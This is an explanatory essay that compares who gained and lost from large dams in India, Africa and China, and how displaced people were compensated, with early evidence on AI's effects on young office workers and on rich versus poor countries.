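Farmers downstream irrigated more land, harvested more and grew more rice, wheat and sugarcane, which need a lot of water. Wages for male farm workers there grew faster and poverty fell. In the dam's own district, poverty rose and production did not clearly increase. Farming there also became riskier. A dam reduced the harm that dry years did to harvests downstream but increased it in its own district, probably because officials held back water to fill the reservoir.

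Some of the irrigation would have happened without the dam, because farmers could have dug wells. India's Planning Commission estimated that the average dam irrigated 8,759 hectares in 1985. Duflo and Pande's estimates imply that the dam added 3,191 hectares of irrigation, or 36 per cent of that figure. Most of the added land is in the dam's own district, where the estimate is so imprecise that the true increase could be zero. The increase in the downstream districts alone is about 10 per cent of the Planning Commission's figure.

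A dam raises poverty by 0.77 points in its own district and lowers it by a total of about 0.27 points across the districts downstream, of which there are 1.75 on average. Duflo and Pande estimate that the rise amounts to roughly 14,500 people. By the same arithmetic, about 5,000 people downstream escaped poverty. The average district gained five dams of its own and ten upstream between 1973 and 1999, which implies a poverty rate 2.35 points higher than it would have been without them. Poverty fell by 23 points over those years, so dams may have reduced the average district's progress by about a tenth. This estimate leaves out benefits spread thinly over a whole state, such as cheaper food.

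To check that 14,500 was plausible, the researchers compared it with the number of people displaced by dams. The World Commission on Dams' average is 31,340 people per dam, of whom about 17,000 would not already have been poor. But that average is probably too high. The World Bank's figure is 13,000, of whom only about 7,000 would not already have been poor. If both that figure and the estimate of 14,500 are right, a typical dam must also have made at least 7,000 people poor without displacing them, perhaps by drying out or waterlogging their fields.

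The rise in poverty is also the least secure of the main results. When Duflo and Pande allowed for the possibility that poverty was already following a different trend in districts suited to dams, the estimate fell from 0.77 to 0.26 and its standard error more than doubled. Five surveys are too few to separate the effect of dams from a trend. River slope, the instrument, also predicts the number of dams in a district less strongly than economists usually want. But a simpler comparison of districts within each state, without the instrument, gives a rise of about 0.27 points, and controlling for trends barely changes it. Poverty probably rose where governments built the dams, but perhaps by a third as much as the main estimate.

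That difference affects the estimate of total poverty. If poverty rose by 0.26 points in the dam's own district, the fall downstream would be slightly larger, and dams would have left poverty in India about the same overall. So the study is much stronger evidence that dams moved poverty from one place to another than that they increased it.

Both versions of the study report the rise of 0.77 points, but their estimates of the downstream gains differ. In the working paper, each dam increases irrigated area by 1.1 per cent and reduces poverty by 0.10 points; in the published version, the figures are 0.33 per cent and 0.15 points. The working paper also gives a return on investment of about 1 per cent, meaning that benefits exceeded costs by that much at a discount rate of 5 per cent. This is not a yearly return, and it turns negative once the economic cost of raising taxes is included. Duflo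 and Pande left the calculation out of the published version and said that it would need further assumptions about the cost of building and running dams.

### Who lost the most

Dams raised poverty more than twice as much in some parts of India as in others, and the difference goes back to how the British collected taxes. In some areas, they gave landlords rights over the land and made them collect taxes from the peasants. Elsewhere, farmers paid individually or as a village. The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer found that, decades after independence, the former landlord districts still had more class conflict, fewer public services and higher infant mortality.

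For this part of the analysis, the published version covers 151 districts that Britain had ruled directly. Each dam raised poverty by about 1.1 points in former landlord districts and 0.4 points in the others. The effect on harvests did not differ measurably between the two groups, so worse dams are unlikely to explain the gap. Duflo and Pande suggest that people in non-landlord districts were better at organising to demand compensation. India had no national law entitling displaced people to a new livelihood, and each project set its own terms, so pressure could make a large difference.

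This is a conjecture, since the researchers had no data on what anyone received. It's also possible that more people in landlord districts had no title to their land and therefore no claim to payment, however well they organised. The evidence for the gap is stronger in the later version than in the working paper, where the difference in the poverty rate was smaller and could have been chance.

Within the affected districts, the burden fell disproportionately on Scheduled Tribes, the communities that India officially recognises as tribal. They made up 8 per cent of the population but 47 per cent of the people displaced by 34 large dams, according to official figures that Duflo and Pande cite. A member of a Scheduled Tribe was therefore about ten times as likely as other Indians to lose a home or land to one of those dams. The 34 dams are a small fraction of India's total and not a random sample,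 but tribal communities often live in the upper parts of river valleys, where reservoirs are built, so some imbalance is to be expected.

Duflo and Pande also tested whether dams raised poverty more in districts with a larger tribal population. They found no clear difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. District averages could also fail to show severe losses among displaced people, because even a dam that displaced 31,000 people would displace only about 2 per cent of a typical district.

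### Dams outside India

In *The distributional impact of large dams* (2011), Eric and Robert Strobl found a similar pattern in Africa. They divided the continent into small river basins and used satellite images to estimate cropland productivity between 1981 and 2000. Cropland downstream of a dam gained productivity, while cropland near the dam tended to lose it during droughts. Because rainfall was low in those years, the net effect was a productivity loss of about 1 per cent. They also thought that new dams in suitable places could bring large gains.

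In *Recently constructed hydropower dams were associated with reduced economic production, population, and greenness in nearby areas* (2022), Peilei Fan and colleagues studied 631 hydropower dams from the early 2000s onwards. Worldwide, output and population within 50 kilometres of the dams were lower than they would have expected without the dams, but output rose near dams in North America and fell near those in the Global South. A circle of 50 kilometres includes land both upstream and downstream, so it mixes the two groups that Duflo and Pande separated. Power lines also carry much of the benefit outside the circle. The results are therefore fair evidence that people living near a hydropower dam often do not gain from it, but weak evidence about whether the dam was worth building.

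### AI and young workers

An Indian dam raises poverty by about 0.2 points when its effect is averaged over its own district and the districts downstream, an increase that is easy to dismiss. The average effect of AI on American jobs also looks small so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines how that effect varies among workers, using records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, a rating of how many of a job's tasks a language model could help with, and compares workers of different ages.

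| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

The comparison starts in November 2022 because OpenAI released ChatGPT that month. The study's headline figure is a 19 per cent gap between young people's employment in exposed jobs and what it would have been had it grown as it did in less exposed jobs. For every 100 young workers employed at the start, there were later 110 in the less exposed jobs and 89 in the exposed ones. Employment in exposed jobs therefore fell by 11 per cent, which left it 19 per cent below 110. Young workers are less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses hardly show in the total.

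The gap may also count some people twice. Suppose a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes a nurse instead. Exposed jobs lose one worker and less exposed jobs gain one, so the gap widens by two even though nobody is out of work. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent. But employment grew in every older age group, by up to 11 per cent, so young people still fell behind.

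Most of the change came from hiring. Firms were no more likely to lose the young workers they already had in exposed jobs, but they took on fewer new ones. Nobody can list the people a company would have hired, whereas a government can list the families in a valley before a dam floods it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic on how people use Claude to separate jobs where AI mostly does the task from jobs where it mostly helps a person do it. Employment of young workers fell in the first group and was flat or rising in the second. One explanation is that AI is better at written knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, than at what people learn on the job. The fall in employment seems hard to reconcile with the customer-support experiment, in which an AI assistant helped new workers most. But a company whose new workers become more productive may hire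 more or fewer of them, depending on how much more work there is for them to do.

Pay has changed much less than employment. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure to AI. Among workers of all ages who stayed at the same firm, those in more exposed jobs got slightly smaller pay rises. The records cover only basic pay, not bonuses or shares, which matter most in some of the most exposed professions.

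In these figures, experienced workers don't appear to have gained as the farmers downstream did. Their employment in exposed jobs grew about as fast as employment in other jobs, so they avoided the loss but had no obvious gain in jobs. If AI has produced large gains, they must be mainly elsewhere, such as in profits, lower prices or better services.

### Did AI cause the gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that it did. They have no equivalent of a river's slope. Jobs with high exposure to AI differ from other jobs in many ways, so comparing the two groups has some of the weaknesses of comparing Indian districts with and without dams. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't has the same problem, because firms choose whether to adopt it.

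Education is the most serious difficulty in measuring AI's effect on young people's employment. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, and the pandemic harmed schooling. In the main statistical comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points behind the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points. That adjustment might remove a cause unrelated to AI, or part of AI's own effect if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university.

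The exposed jobs also boomed in the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed jobs, they gained about 13 points by the middle of 2020 and then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 came after November 2022, and the gap was still widening in the middle of 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, so the fall was more than a return to normal.

It's also unclear how closely the payroll firms resemble the rest of the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 per cent in the ADP data but about 2 per cent in the Census Bureau's large household survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey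 explain part of the difference. The evidence for a real gap is therefore good for the office jobs people worry about most, but poor for young workers in general.

In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by about 19 per cent in the American states where people use Claude most. The fall was smallest in the states where they use it least. This is evidence that AI contributed to the decline, although states that use a lot of AI also have other things in common, including large technology industries.

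### Evidence from other countries

Studies elsewhere agree more on the fall in hiring than on its cause. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. According to Gizmodo, an Irish government report also found that employers had adjusted mostly by hiring fewer people rather than by dismissing staff.

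Economists at the French finance ministry were more cautious, concluding in the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on jobs. They did see signs of a slowdown in the employment of young workers, and the first redundancies linked to AI in finance and information technology. They also warned that some firms blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway.

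Canada gives more reason to doubt that AI is responsible. Employment there grew between late 2022 and the end of 2025 both in jobs exposed to AI and in less exposed ones. Growth was generally weaker among younger employees, but it was also weaker among less educated employees, who tend to work in less exposed jobs.

The strongest evidence of no effect is probably still Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Denmark, which identifies the workers who used AI, while most other studies infer use from job titles. It covers 11 exposed occupations, including software development and customer support, and found no significant effect in any of them. But its records stop in 2024, and the American gap has widened since then. It also mainly follows people who already had jobs in those occupations, so if employers adjust by not hiring, it would miss many of the losers.

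Together, these studies indicate that AI had not caused mass unemployment by the middle of 2026, but had probably made it harder for some young people to start a career in office work. The size of this effect is unknown, and an estimate near zero is still defensible outside a few industries.

Employers' expectations don't settle the question either. Genre and Parpais describe an early 2026 survey of about 7,000 French firms, which expected AI to reduce employment moderately over three years. The Banque de France (2026) analysed a wider survey of the euro area and found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively expected to add jobs faster. Both can be right, because a firm that uses AI well may grow by taking customers from firms that don't, just as factories in the Tennessee Valley grew partly at the expense of other places.

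Young graduates may also be better placed than other exposed workers to recover from a setback, so the people who stand to lose the most money from AI may not be the ones who would find the loss hardest to cope with. Manning and Aguirre (2026), cited by Brookings, used factors such as savings, age and transferable skills to assess who could adapt if AI took their job. They identified about 6 million American workers with high exposure and little capacity to adapt, most of them women in clerical and administrative work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and that employment fell more steeply for young women.

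### Which countries gain

The split between countries could matter more than the split between age groups. The International Monetary Fund paper *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI could affect about 60 per cent of jobs in rich countries and 26 per cent in low-income ones, where more people do farm and manual work. Poor countries would therefore suffer less disruption at first, but they would also have fewer jobs that AI could make more productive.

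In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Cerutti and colleagues, another group at the Fund, modeled the world economy using the two effects, each country's readiness to use AI, and its access to data and chips. They estimated that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in rich countries as in low-income ones. Better preparation and access in poor countries would narrow the gap but probably not close it. The estimate is closer to a warning than a forecast because it depends on assumptions about how well each country will use the technology.

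In that model, poor countries gain less than rich ones, but they still gain. This outcome would be consistent with a promise that everyone will be better off, but it would break a promise of fair shares. In India, by contrast, the district with the dam seems to have become poorer in absolute terms.

Data on AI use are consistent with the model. In Anthropic's economic index for September 2025, Singapore's share of Claude use was more than four times its share of the world's working-age population, while India's was about a quarter of its population share and Nigeria's a fifth. The index covers only one company's product, and poorer countries may rely more on cheaper models. The Banque de France found a similar pattern within the euro area, where countries that had invested more in AI also planned to invest more in future, so the gaps between them may widen.

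A country can also lose from AI that it hardly uses. Companies in rich countries have moved a lot of customer-support work to India and the Philippines, and it's among the work that AI does best. If they replace those workers with AI, the savings will be in one country and the job losses in another. A government in India could have taxed the farmers downstream to pay the people in the valley, but no government has that power across both the United States and the Philippines.

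## What displaced people lose

A district's poverty rate shows little about the families whose houses ended up under a reservoir, so researchers have to find those families and ask what happened to them. Michael Cernea compared a large number of such field studies and kept finding the same losses in different countries. In the early 1990s he turned them into a checklist, the Impoverishment Risks and Reconstruction model, which became the leading framework for research on resettlement. *IRR* lists eight risks, and the table pairs each one with something that happened to displaced people on a real project. The examples are severe cases, not averages.

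| Risk | What people lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Landlessness | Fields and pasture | At Kiambere, Kenya, the average farm shrank from 13 hectares to 6 |
| Joblessness | Wages, customers, work on other people's land | In five villages at Talcher, India, unemployment rose from 9 to 44 per cent |
| Homelessness | A permanent house | On one group of Indian irrigation schemes, 59 per cent of families had only temporary or semi-permanent houses 10 to 15 years later |
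| Marginalisation | Economic standing and social status | At Kulekhani, Nepal, most displaced people ended up worse off, partly because their new land was less productive |
| Food insecurity | A reliable supply of food | At Sri Lanka's Victoria Dam, about 55 per cent of resettled families still received food stamps long afterwards |
| Illness and death | Health | Beside the Akosombo reservoir in Ghana, infection with schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, rose from about 2 per cent to 75 per cent of adults |
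| Loss of common property | Shared forests, grazing, fishing and burial grounds | At Rengali, India, every family had shared grazing before the move and 24 per cent had it afterwards |
| Breakup of communities | Relatives and neighbours who help | At Hirakud, displaced households still did not fit into their new villages many years later |

Cernea meant the list as a warning that planners could act on, not a forecast of what must happen. He took from the sociologist Robert Merton the idea of a self-destroying prophecy, a prediction that fails because people hear it and act. Each risk gives planners a task, so landlessness calls for new land and joblessness for new jobs. This makes the model useful but hard to test, because when displaced people don't become poor, the warning may have been wrong or the planners may have listened to it. The list also leaves out gains, such as a village's first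 school, so it can't show whether people were better off overall.

### How one loss led to another at Kariba

The best-documented chain of losses began at the Kariba Dam, on the Zambezi between what are now Zambia and Zimbabwe. The colonial authorities built it between 1956 and 1960 and moved 57,000 people, most of them Tonga farmers. The anthropologists Thayer Scudder and Elizabeth Colson had studied the Tonga just before the move and kept going back for decades.

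Before the dam, the river flooded every year and left fresh silt on its banks. The Tonga planted gardens there as the water fell and other fields when the rains came, so a family could harvest twice a year. Most of the places they moved to had no river gardens, and much of the soil was poorer. They also had to clear new fields before planting, which meant a year or more without a normal harvest.

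Food shortages and illness came at the same time. The government sent about 6,000 people to Lusitu, a dry area below the dam, where they crowded around too few sources of water, and dysentery killed many of the children. In 1959 a sudden illness killed more than 50 people there, mostly women and children. Doctors never established the cause, but they suspected that people had eaten a poisonous plant they gathered in the unfamiliar area.

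The move also separated people from those who might have helped them. According to Ishimoto (2012), the Tonga had lived in neighbourhoods of 300 to 2,000 people, where ritual leaders regulated farming. Officials split the people of one chief between two areas more than 200 kilometres apart, and a new road properly reconnected them only about sixty years later. The road has also brought wealthier outsiders who want the farmers' land and water.

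On the southern bank, the government set aside much of the surrounding upland for wildlife. Families who already had too little good land could no longer gather firewood, herbs and wild vegetables there, and the state could punish them as poachers if they hunted. Stephen Murota, who directs a local trust, complains in NewsDay's *The forgotten river people of Binga* that the Tonga in Zimbabwe received no compensation and still can't get permits to fish in the lake.

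Living conditions on the Zambian side improved for a while. The government at first reserved the lake's fishery for local people. Catches boomed in the early 1960s, and many fishermen bought cattle with the money. By the early 1970s, Scudder thought most people were living better than before the move. But the fishing had declined by then, the price of Zambia's copper collapsed in the mid-1970s, and the war in Rhodesia spread into the valley. Living standards fell again. A visitor would probably have judged the resettlement a failure in 1960, a success in 1972 and a failure again in 1985.

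### How often people end up worse off

Kariba might have been unusually bad. In *A Comparative Survey of Dam-induced Resettlement in 50 Cases*, Scudder (2005) looked for a pattern across dams, using journal articles, doctoral theses, World Bank evaluations and case studies from the World Commission on Dams. For each dam he recorded the resettlement policy, five of Cernea's eight risks, and how living standards had changed for most of the people who moved. Eight of the dams were in the United States, Canada and Norway, and the rest were mostly in poorer countries.

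Scudder had enough information to judge the result at 44 of the 50 dams. Living standards improved at three, returned to their old level at five and fell at 36, or 82 per cent.

He could include only dams that somebody had written about, so the sample wasn't random, and researchers may be more likely to study dams that caused trouble. The six dams without enough data can't change the result much, because even if living standards had risen at all six, they would still have fallen at 72 per cent of the 50.

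The survey has no comparison groups, which is a more serious gap. Scudder compared people's lives after the move with their lives before it, not with how they would have lived without the dam. Where incomes in the rest of the country were rising, some of the five "restored" cases may be failures. In a country whose economy shrank, as Zambia's did, some families would have become poorer even without a dam. Most countries grew over the period, so the survey probably understates the harm more often than it exaggerates it, though this is a guess because the 44 places differed.

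Fourteen years later, *The Impacts on Livelihoods and Social Capital from Dam-Induced Resettlement* (Minardi, 2019) reviewed only journal articles, covering 101 cases at 50 hydroelectric dams in 21 countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Minardi and three other students read the articles and recorded each kind of gain or loss, after checking that they coded the same text in roughly the same way.

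In 90 of the 101 cases, people suffered at least one loss. They had less land in 53 cases and worse soil in 31. Their social ties weakened in 23, their health declined in 22 and their income fell in 22. Buildings and services were the only area in which gains outnumbered losses, because many projects provided schools, clinics or electricity.

The figure of 90 is weaker evidence than Scudder's result, though it sounds worse. One loss was enough to put a case among the 90, even if larger gains outweighed it. The 101 cases are also far from independent, since twelve concern the Three Gorges Dam in China and ten concern Ghana's Bui Dam. The counts for particular losses, however, are probably too low, because a researcher who went to study fishing might not have mentioned depression.

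Displacement can break up a community. Before Brazil built the Machadinho Dam, 26 of the households surveyed in one article from Minardi's review visited other families six to ten times a month. After the move, six did. Neighbours who no longer visit are also less likely to lend seed or help with a harvest, so this loss can easily reduce income.

Most of the studies took place during construction or soon after the move, when people were likely to be worst off. Only seven of the 101 cases followed people over time, and only one, at Kariba, reported on more than one generation. Galipeau, Ingman and Tilt (2013) noted that very little research compares people's circumstances before and after a dam displaces them. Two studies that took a longer view, in India and China, reached much more favourable conclusions.

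### Sardar Sarovar after thirty years

The Sardar Sarovar Dam in the Indian state of Gujarat displaced more than 100,000 people and became the most disputed dam in the country. Its reservoir flooded only the lower parts of some villages, so the government moved the families there and let their neighbours on higher ground stay. Aiyar and Kaushal (2018), in *Are Resettled Oustees from the Sardar Sarovar Dam Project Better off Today*, used this difference in elevation to compare the families who moved with those who stayed, about three decades later.

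In May and June 2017, interviewers surveyed 401 resettled households in 25 villages, 401 households in four villages that the reservoir had partly flooded, and 402 households in nine forest villages further away. Most people in all three groups belonged to tribal communities.

| Share of households, per cent | Resettled | Neighbours who stayed | Villages further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own a mobile phone | 88 | 59 | 75 |
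| Own a motorcycle or scooter | 61 | 31 | 46 |
| Have electricity | 95 | 71 | 93 |
| Have access to a school | 99 | 51 | 77 |
| Have access to a public health centre | 37 | 13 | 41 |
| Have access to a hospital | 14 | 4 | 30 |
| Have drinking water | 45 | 33 | 67 |
| Live by farm labour or a marginal plot | 4 | 23 | 22 |

The resettled families were clearly better off than the neighbours who stayed. Critics of the dam, including independent reviewers for the World Bank, had feared that the families would fall into debt and lose their new land to moneylenders. In 2017, 85 per cent of the families still owned land, and more than half grew cotton, a cash crop, compared with 21 per cent of their former neighbours.

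Gujarat offered families displaced by the Narmada dam unusually good terms. It promised five acres (about two hectares) to every man over 18 in these families, however little the family had farmed in the forest, so a father and two grown sons could together receive 15 acres. The government found farmers who were willing to sell, and families could visit the land and choose. The land had access to the dam's canal water, so some of the people the dam displaced could also benefit from it. Aiyar thinks the dam's opponents were wrong about it, but in Swaminomics' *Medha Patkar was wrong on Narmada project* he credits them with persuading a tribunal to award land and not only cash.

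A boy who was 17 at the cut-off date got nothing, while his older brother got five acres. This was the most common grievance the researchers heard.

Shripad Dharmadhikary and Nandini Oza, who had campaigned full-time against the dam for 12 years, criticised the findings in Scroll.in. They pointed out that the neighbours who stayed lived in remote hills, where the rising water had made travel almost impossible without a motorboat. This is a strong objection, because if the dam made the neighbours poorer too, part of the gap in the table comes from harm to them, not from gains to the people who moved.

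The villages further away avoid some of this problem, but about 30 per cent of their households lived near a mining company's medical and other facilities, and 39 per cent had received drinking water and other services from the dam project itself. Aiyar and Kaushal therefore put the comparison with these villages in an appendix. Compared with households there, the resettled families still owned more phones, motorcycles and land, but had worse access to hospitals and drinking water.

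The comparison with neighbours also rests on just four villages. In those villages, 94 per cent of literate respondents and 32 per cent of illiterate ones reported access to a school. People in the same village live near the same school, so either the literate respondents mostly lived in villages that had one, or people were reporting whether they used a school. In the first case, a good part of the gap between displaced people and their neighbours could depend on which villages had a school or a road.

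The study may also have missed families who failed and left, because the interviewers drew their sample from large resettlement villages. It leaves out about 42,000 displaced families from two neighbouring states, Maharashtra and Madhya Pradesh, whose governments have a worse reputation for resettlement. Aiyar and Kaushal admit they chose the state with the best reputation. Their results show that displaced people can do well with good land and water, but not that they usually do.

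Dharmadhikary and Oza also found it pathetic that, after thirty years and a great deal of public money, 55 per cent of the resettled families had no drinking water. That is a fair criticism of the government, but it isn't evidence that the move made people worse off, since even more of their former neighbours had no drinking water.

What people said they wanted is awkward for both sides. The interviewers asked resettled families whether they would exchange their present land for as much land as they once had, in the dry part of their old village. About 54 per cent said yes and 30 per cent said no. Aiyar and Kaushal put this down to nostalgia and attachment to ancestral land. Dharmadhikary and Oza replied that the forest and river had also supplied fodder, fruit and fish. The survey counted scooters and televisions but not wild food, so it can't settle the argument. Not everyone in the hills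 wanted to stay, either. When the interviewers asked whether they would accept the same compensation package, 31 per cent of the neighbours and 52 per cent of people in villages further away said they would.

### Recovery at the Three Gorges

China's government moved 1.13 million people for the Three Gorges Dam and tried to treat their resettlement as a development programme. It paid for roads and other infrastructure, encouraged companies to create jobs, and later directed some of the dam's revenue to the region.

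Brooke Wilmsen surveyed 521 of the displaced households twice. The first survey asked about life in 2003, within five years of their move. Houses and infrastructure were better, but incomes had generally fallen, temporary work had replaced permanent jobs, and many families were struggling to meet basic needs. *After the Deluge* (Wilmsen, 2016) found substantial gains eight years later. Incomes had generally grown and become more equal, food was more secure, and people with jobs in enterprises tended to earn more.

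Rural households did well too. *Is Land-based Resettlement Still Appropriate for Rural People in China* (Wilmsen, 2018) describes how they combined plots of land, specialised in particular crops, took other work or sent family members to work elsewhere. Land remained essential even as other jobs became more important, partly because it let families change at their own pace.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the resettlement programme, because China's economy more than doubled between 2003 and 2011 and there was no proper control group. *Following resettled people over time* (2017), which explains how the surveys worked, describes using the nearby city of Yichang as a rough comparison, although the dam had probably helped its economy. The gains are also measured from 2003, a very bad year for many of the families. The researchers had to rely on people's memories for information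 about life before the move.

Only 351 of the 521 households answered the second survey, and 55 of those that didn't had moved away for good. The households that dropped out were no poorer than the rest in 2003, which is reassuring, but nobody knows how they did afterwards.

Other researchers interviewed people before and after they moved for the Three Gorges Dam and compared them with people who did not have to move. In the short term, the displaced people had better housing, but most of the other changes were for the worse. The evidence for this harm is stronger than the later surveys' evidence that the displacement ended well. But most of the studies in Minardi's review ended too early to distinguish families that recovered after, say, five hard years from those that never recovered.

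### When people lose a job and keep their home

Someone who loses a job to AI still has a house, neighbours and, in rich countries, usually some unemployment insurance. Most of Cernea's eight risks therefore follow only indirectly, if at all. Joblessness follows directly, and marginalisation is likely too, because people often have to take work with lower pay and status. Landlessness has a rough equivalent, since a skilled worker's main asset may be twenty years of experience in one occupation, which loses most of its value if nobody pays for that work any more. Homelessness and hunger depend mostly on savings and public benefits. People are unlikely to lose grazing land to AI, and a community breaks up only if many people in the same place lose their work.

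Evidence on job loss is better than evidence on displacement by dams, because payroll and tax records let economists follow workers for decades and compare them with similar workers who kept their jobs. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with one employer. Five years after a mass layoff, those who lost their jobs were still earning about 25 per cent less than they would have otherwise. Many had found new jobs, but at lower pay.

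Pennsylvania's heavy industry was collapsing at the time, which made the state an unusually bad place to lose a job. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter's *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) covered the whole United States and added up men's losses over twenty years, giving later losses less weight. A man who lost a steady job in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of his old earnings if unemployment was below 6 per cent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. Losing a job costs twice as much when many other people are looking for work, which is a reason to worry about how fast AI replaces people as well as how many.

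Job loss can also make people ill. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the year after a layoff. The effect shrank but lasted for at least twenty years. It implied a loss of one to one and a half years of life expectancy for a man who lost his job at 40.

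Competition from Chinese imports shows what happens when the losses are concentrated. In *Trade Adjustment* (2014), David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and colleagues followed individual American workers from 1992 to 2007. Over that period, a worker in a heavily exposed industry earned nearly half a year's pay less in total than a similar worker in a lightly exposed one. Low-paid workers bore more of the loss, while better-paid ones tended to move to other employers and lost little. Autor, Dorn and Hanson later found that employment in the hardest-hit areas was still depressed in 2019, nearly a decade after the surge in imports had levelled off. In those areas fewer young adults married and more children grew up in poverty, which is fairly close to the last risk on Cernea's list.

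These studies mostly concern people who lost a job while their occupation survived elsewhere. If AI replaces a whole occupation, losses could be larger because there may be no similar job to move to. However, *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2023), by Per-Anders Edin, Tiernan Evans, Georg Graetz and colleagues, followed Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013 and found milder losses than this suggests. Workers whose occupations declined earned about 2 to 5 per cent less in total over that period than similar workers, though the lowest earners in each occupation lost considerably more. The average loss was probably small because the decline was slow enough for employers to cut jobs by not replacing people who left.

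Telephone operators were displaced more suddenly. Between 1920 and 1940, the American telephone company AT&T replaced them with mechanical switches, city by city, when the job was one of the most common for young women. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that later generations of young women took other jobs, such as secretarial work, and were as likely to be employed as before. But women who were already operators when the switches arrived were more likely to be out of work or in worse-paid jobs ten years later.

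So far the pattern with AI seems to be the opposite, with experienced workers keeping their jobs and companies hiring fewer young people. The closest precedent is probably people who leave university during a recession. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession started out earning about 9 per cent less, and that the gap closed within ten years as they moved to better employers. Graduates from less prestigious programmes recovered more slowly. But recessions end, and graduates then find the jobs they had wanted. If AI permanently does the work that new recruits used to learn on, expecting them to recover within ten years may be too optimistic.

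Nobody can yet have measured the ten-year cost of losing a job to AI, because ChatGPT is only four years old. Studies of the first months found modest effects. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, 2024) looked at freelancers on Upwork, a website where companies hire people for individual jobs. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers in the most affected kinds of work, such as writing, got about 2 per cent fewer jobs and earned about 5 per cent less. A good track record did not protect them. Those figures come from much weaker AI than companies can use now, and freelancers may have found other income that Upwork doesn't record.

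There is better evidence on whether such workers can retrain. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses records of more than 1.6 million spells of publicly funded job training in the United States between 2012 and 2023. Training raised the earnings of people from occupations exposed to AI, but by about a quarter less than for people from less exposed ones. Those who trained for jobs that use a lot of AI gained 29 per cent less than those who chose more general training. Nearly all of these people lost their jobs before AI could do much of their work, and some of the occupations they trained for are now exposed to AI.

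## Why compensation fell short

Nearly every project that displaces people pays them something. Michael Cernea reviewed decades of field research in *An Exchange on the Compensation Principle in Resettlement* (Cernea and Kanbur, 2002) and concluded that researchers had always found compensation to be too low. This is slightly overstated, since some Chinese projects did well, but the failures follow a pattern. For a family to regain its standard of living, officials have to count it, accept its claim, price its losses and pay on time, and the family then has to turn the money into a living. Modest errors at each step compound. If each of the five steps preserved 90 per cent of the value, the family would end up with 59 per cent.

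### Getting on the list

In the early 1990s the World Bank reviewed all the projects in its 1986–1993 portfolio that involved resettlement. Its report, *Resettlement and development*, is best known for finding that these projects were displacing 625,000 more people than first estimated. Human Rights Watch (2015) gives the review's total as 2.5 million people, so the first estimates had missed at least a quarter of them.

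Forecasts for some individual projects underestimated displacement by much more. When the Bank approved its loan for Sardar Sarovar, it assumed that the dam would displace about 33,000 people. River Resource Hub's *Dammed, Displaced and Forgotten* puts the number at 350,000. That figure comes from campaigners and is higher than most, but even 100,000 would be three times the forecast. According to MCRG's *An Overview of Revisions to the World Bank Resettlement Policy*, the independent review of the dam found that nobody knew the scale of the displacement when the parties signed the loans in 1985. At Ruzizi II, a hydropower project in central Africa, planners expected to displace fewer than 200 people, but the project displaced 15,000.

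Twenty years later, the Bank's records were worse. Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank admits serious flaws in resettlement policy* (2015) reports that the Bank's 2014 review had numbers of affected people for only 204 of 747 active projects, and that the Bank could not tell how many people had received compensation or new land. In 2010, the Bank's own evaluators had already complained about missing statistics. The World Bank (2015) conceded that its systems made it difficult to find out how many people its projects affected, and announced a new database. The journalists' consortium ICIJ estimated from the Bank's records that 3.4 million people lost their homes, their land or part of their livelihood to its projects between 2004 and 2013.

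Other people are missing because the rules leave them out. Each project defines in advance who counts as affected, and its boundaries often cut across communities, according to *Improving Post-Relocation Support for People Resettled by Infrastructure Development* (2021). A farm labourer loses work when a reservoir covers the fields, but owns nothing that the project has to buy. Sometimes officials reinterpret the rules to save money. Cernea cites a case in India, described by the anthropologist David Maybury-Lewis, where displaced tribal people had a right to extra compensation. Administrators said these people weren't really tribal because their culture had Hindu features.

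Many families also farm land by customary right, without title. The economist David Pearce argued in *The Economics of Involuntary Resettlement* (1999), a World Bank volume edited by Cernea, that they should get the same terms as titled owners, because a family that loses its field is just as badly off whether or not it has a document. He admitted that outsiders may invent customary claims to get compensation. But any compensation scheme runs that risk, and it is a weak reason for paying nothing to the people who really live there.

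### Pricing the loss and paying for it

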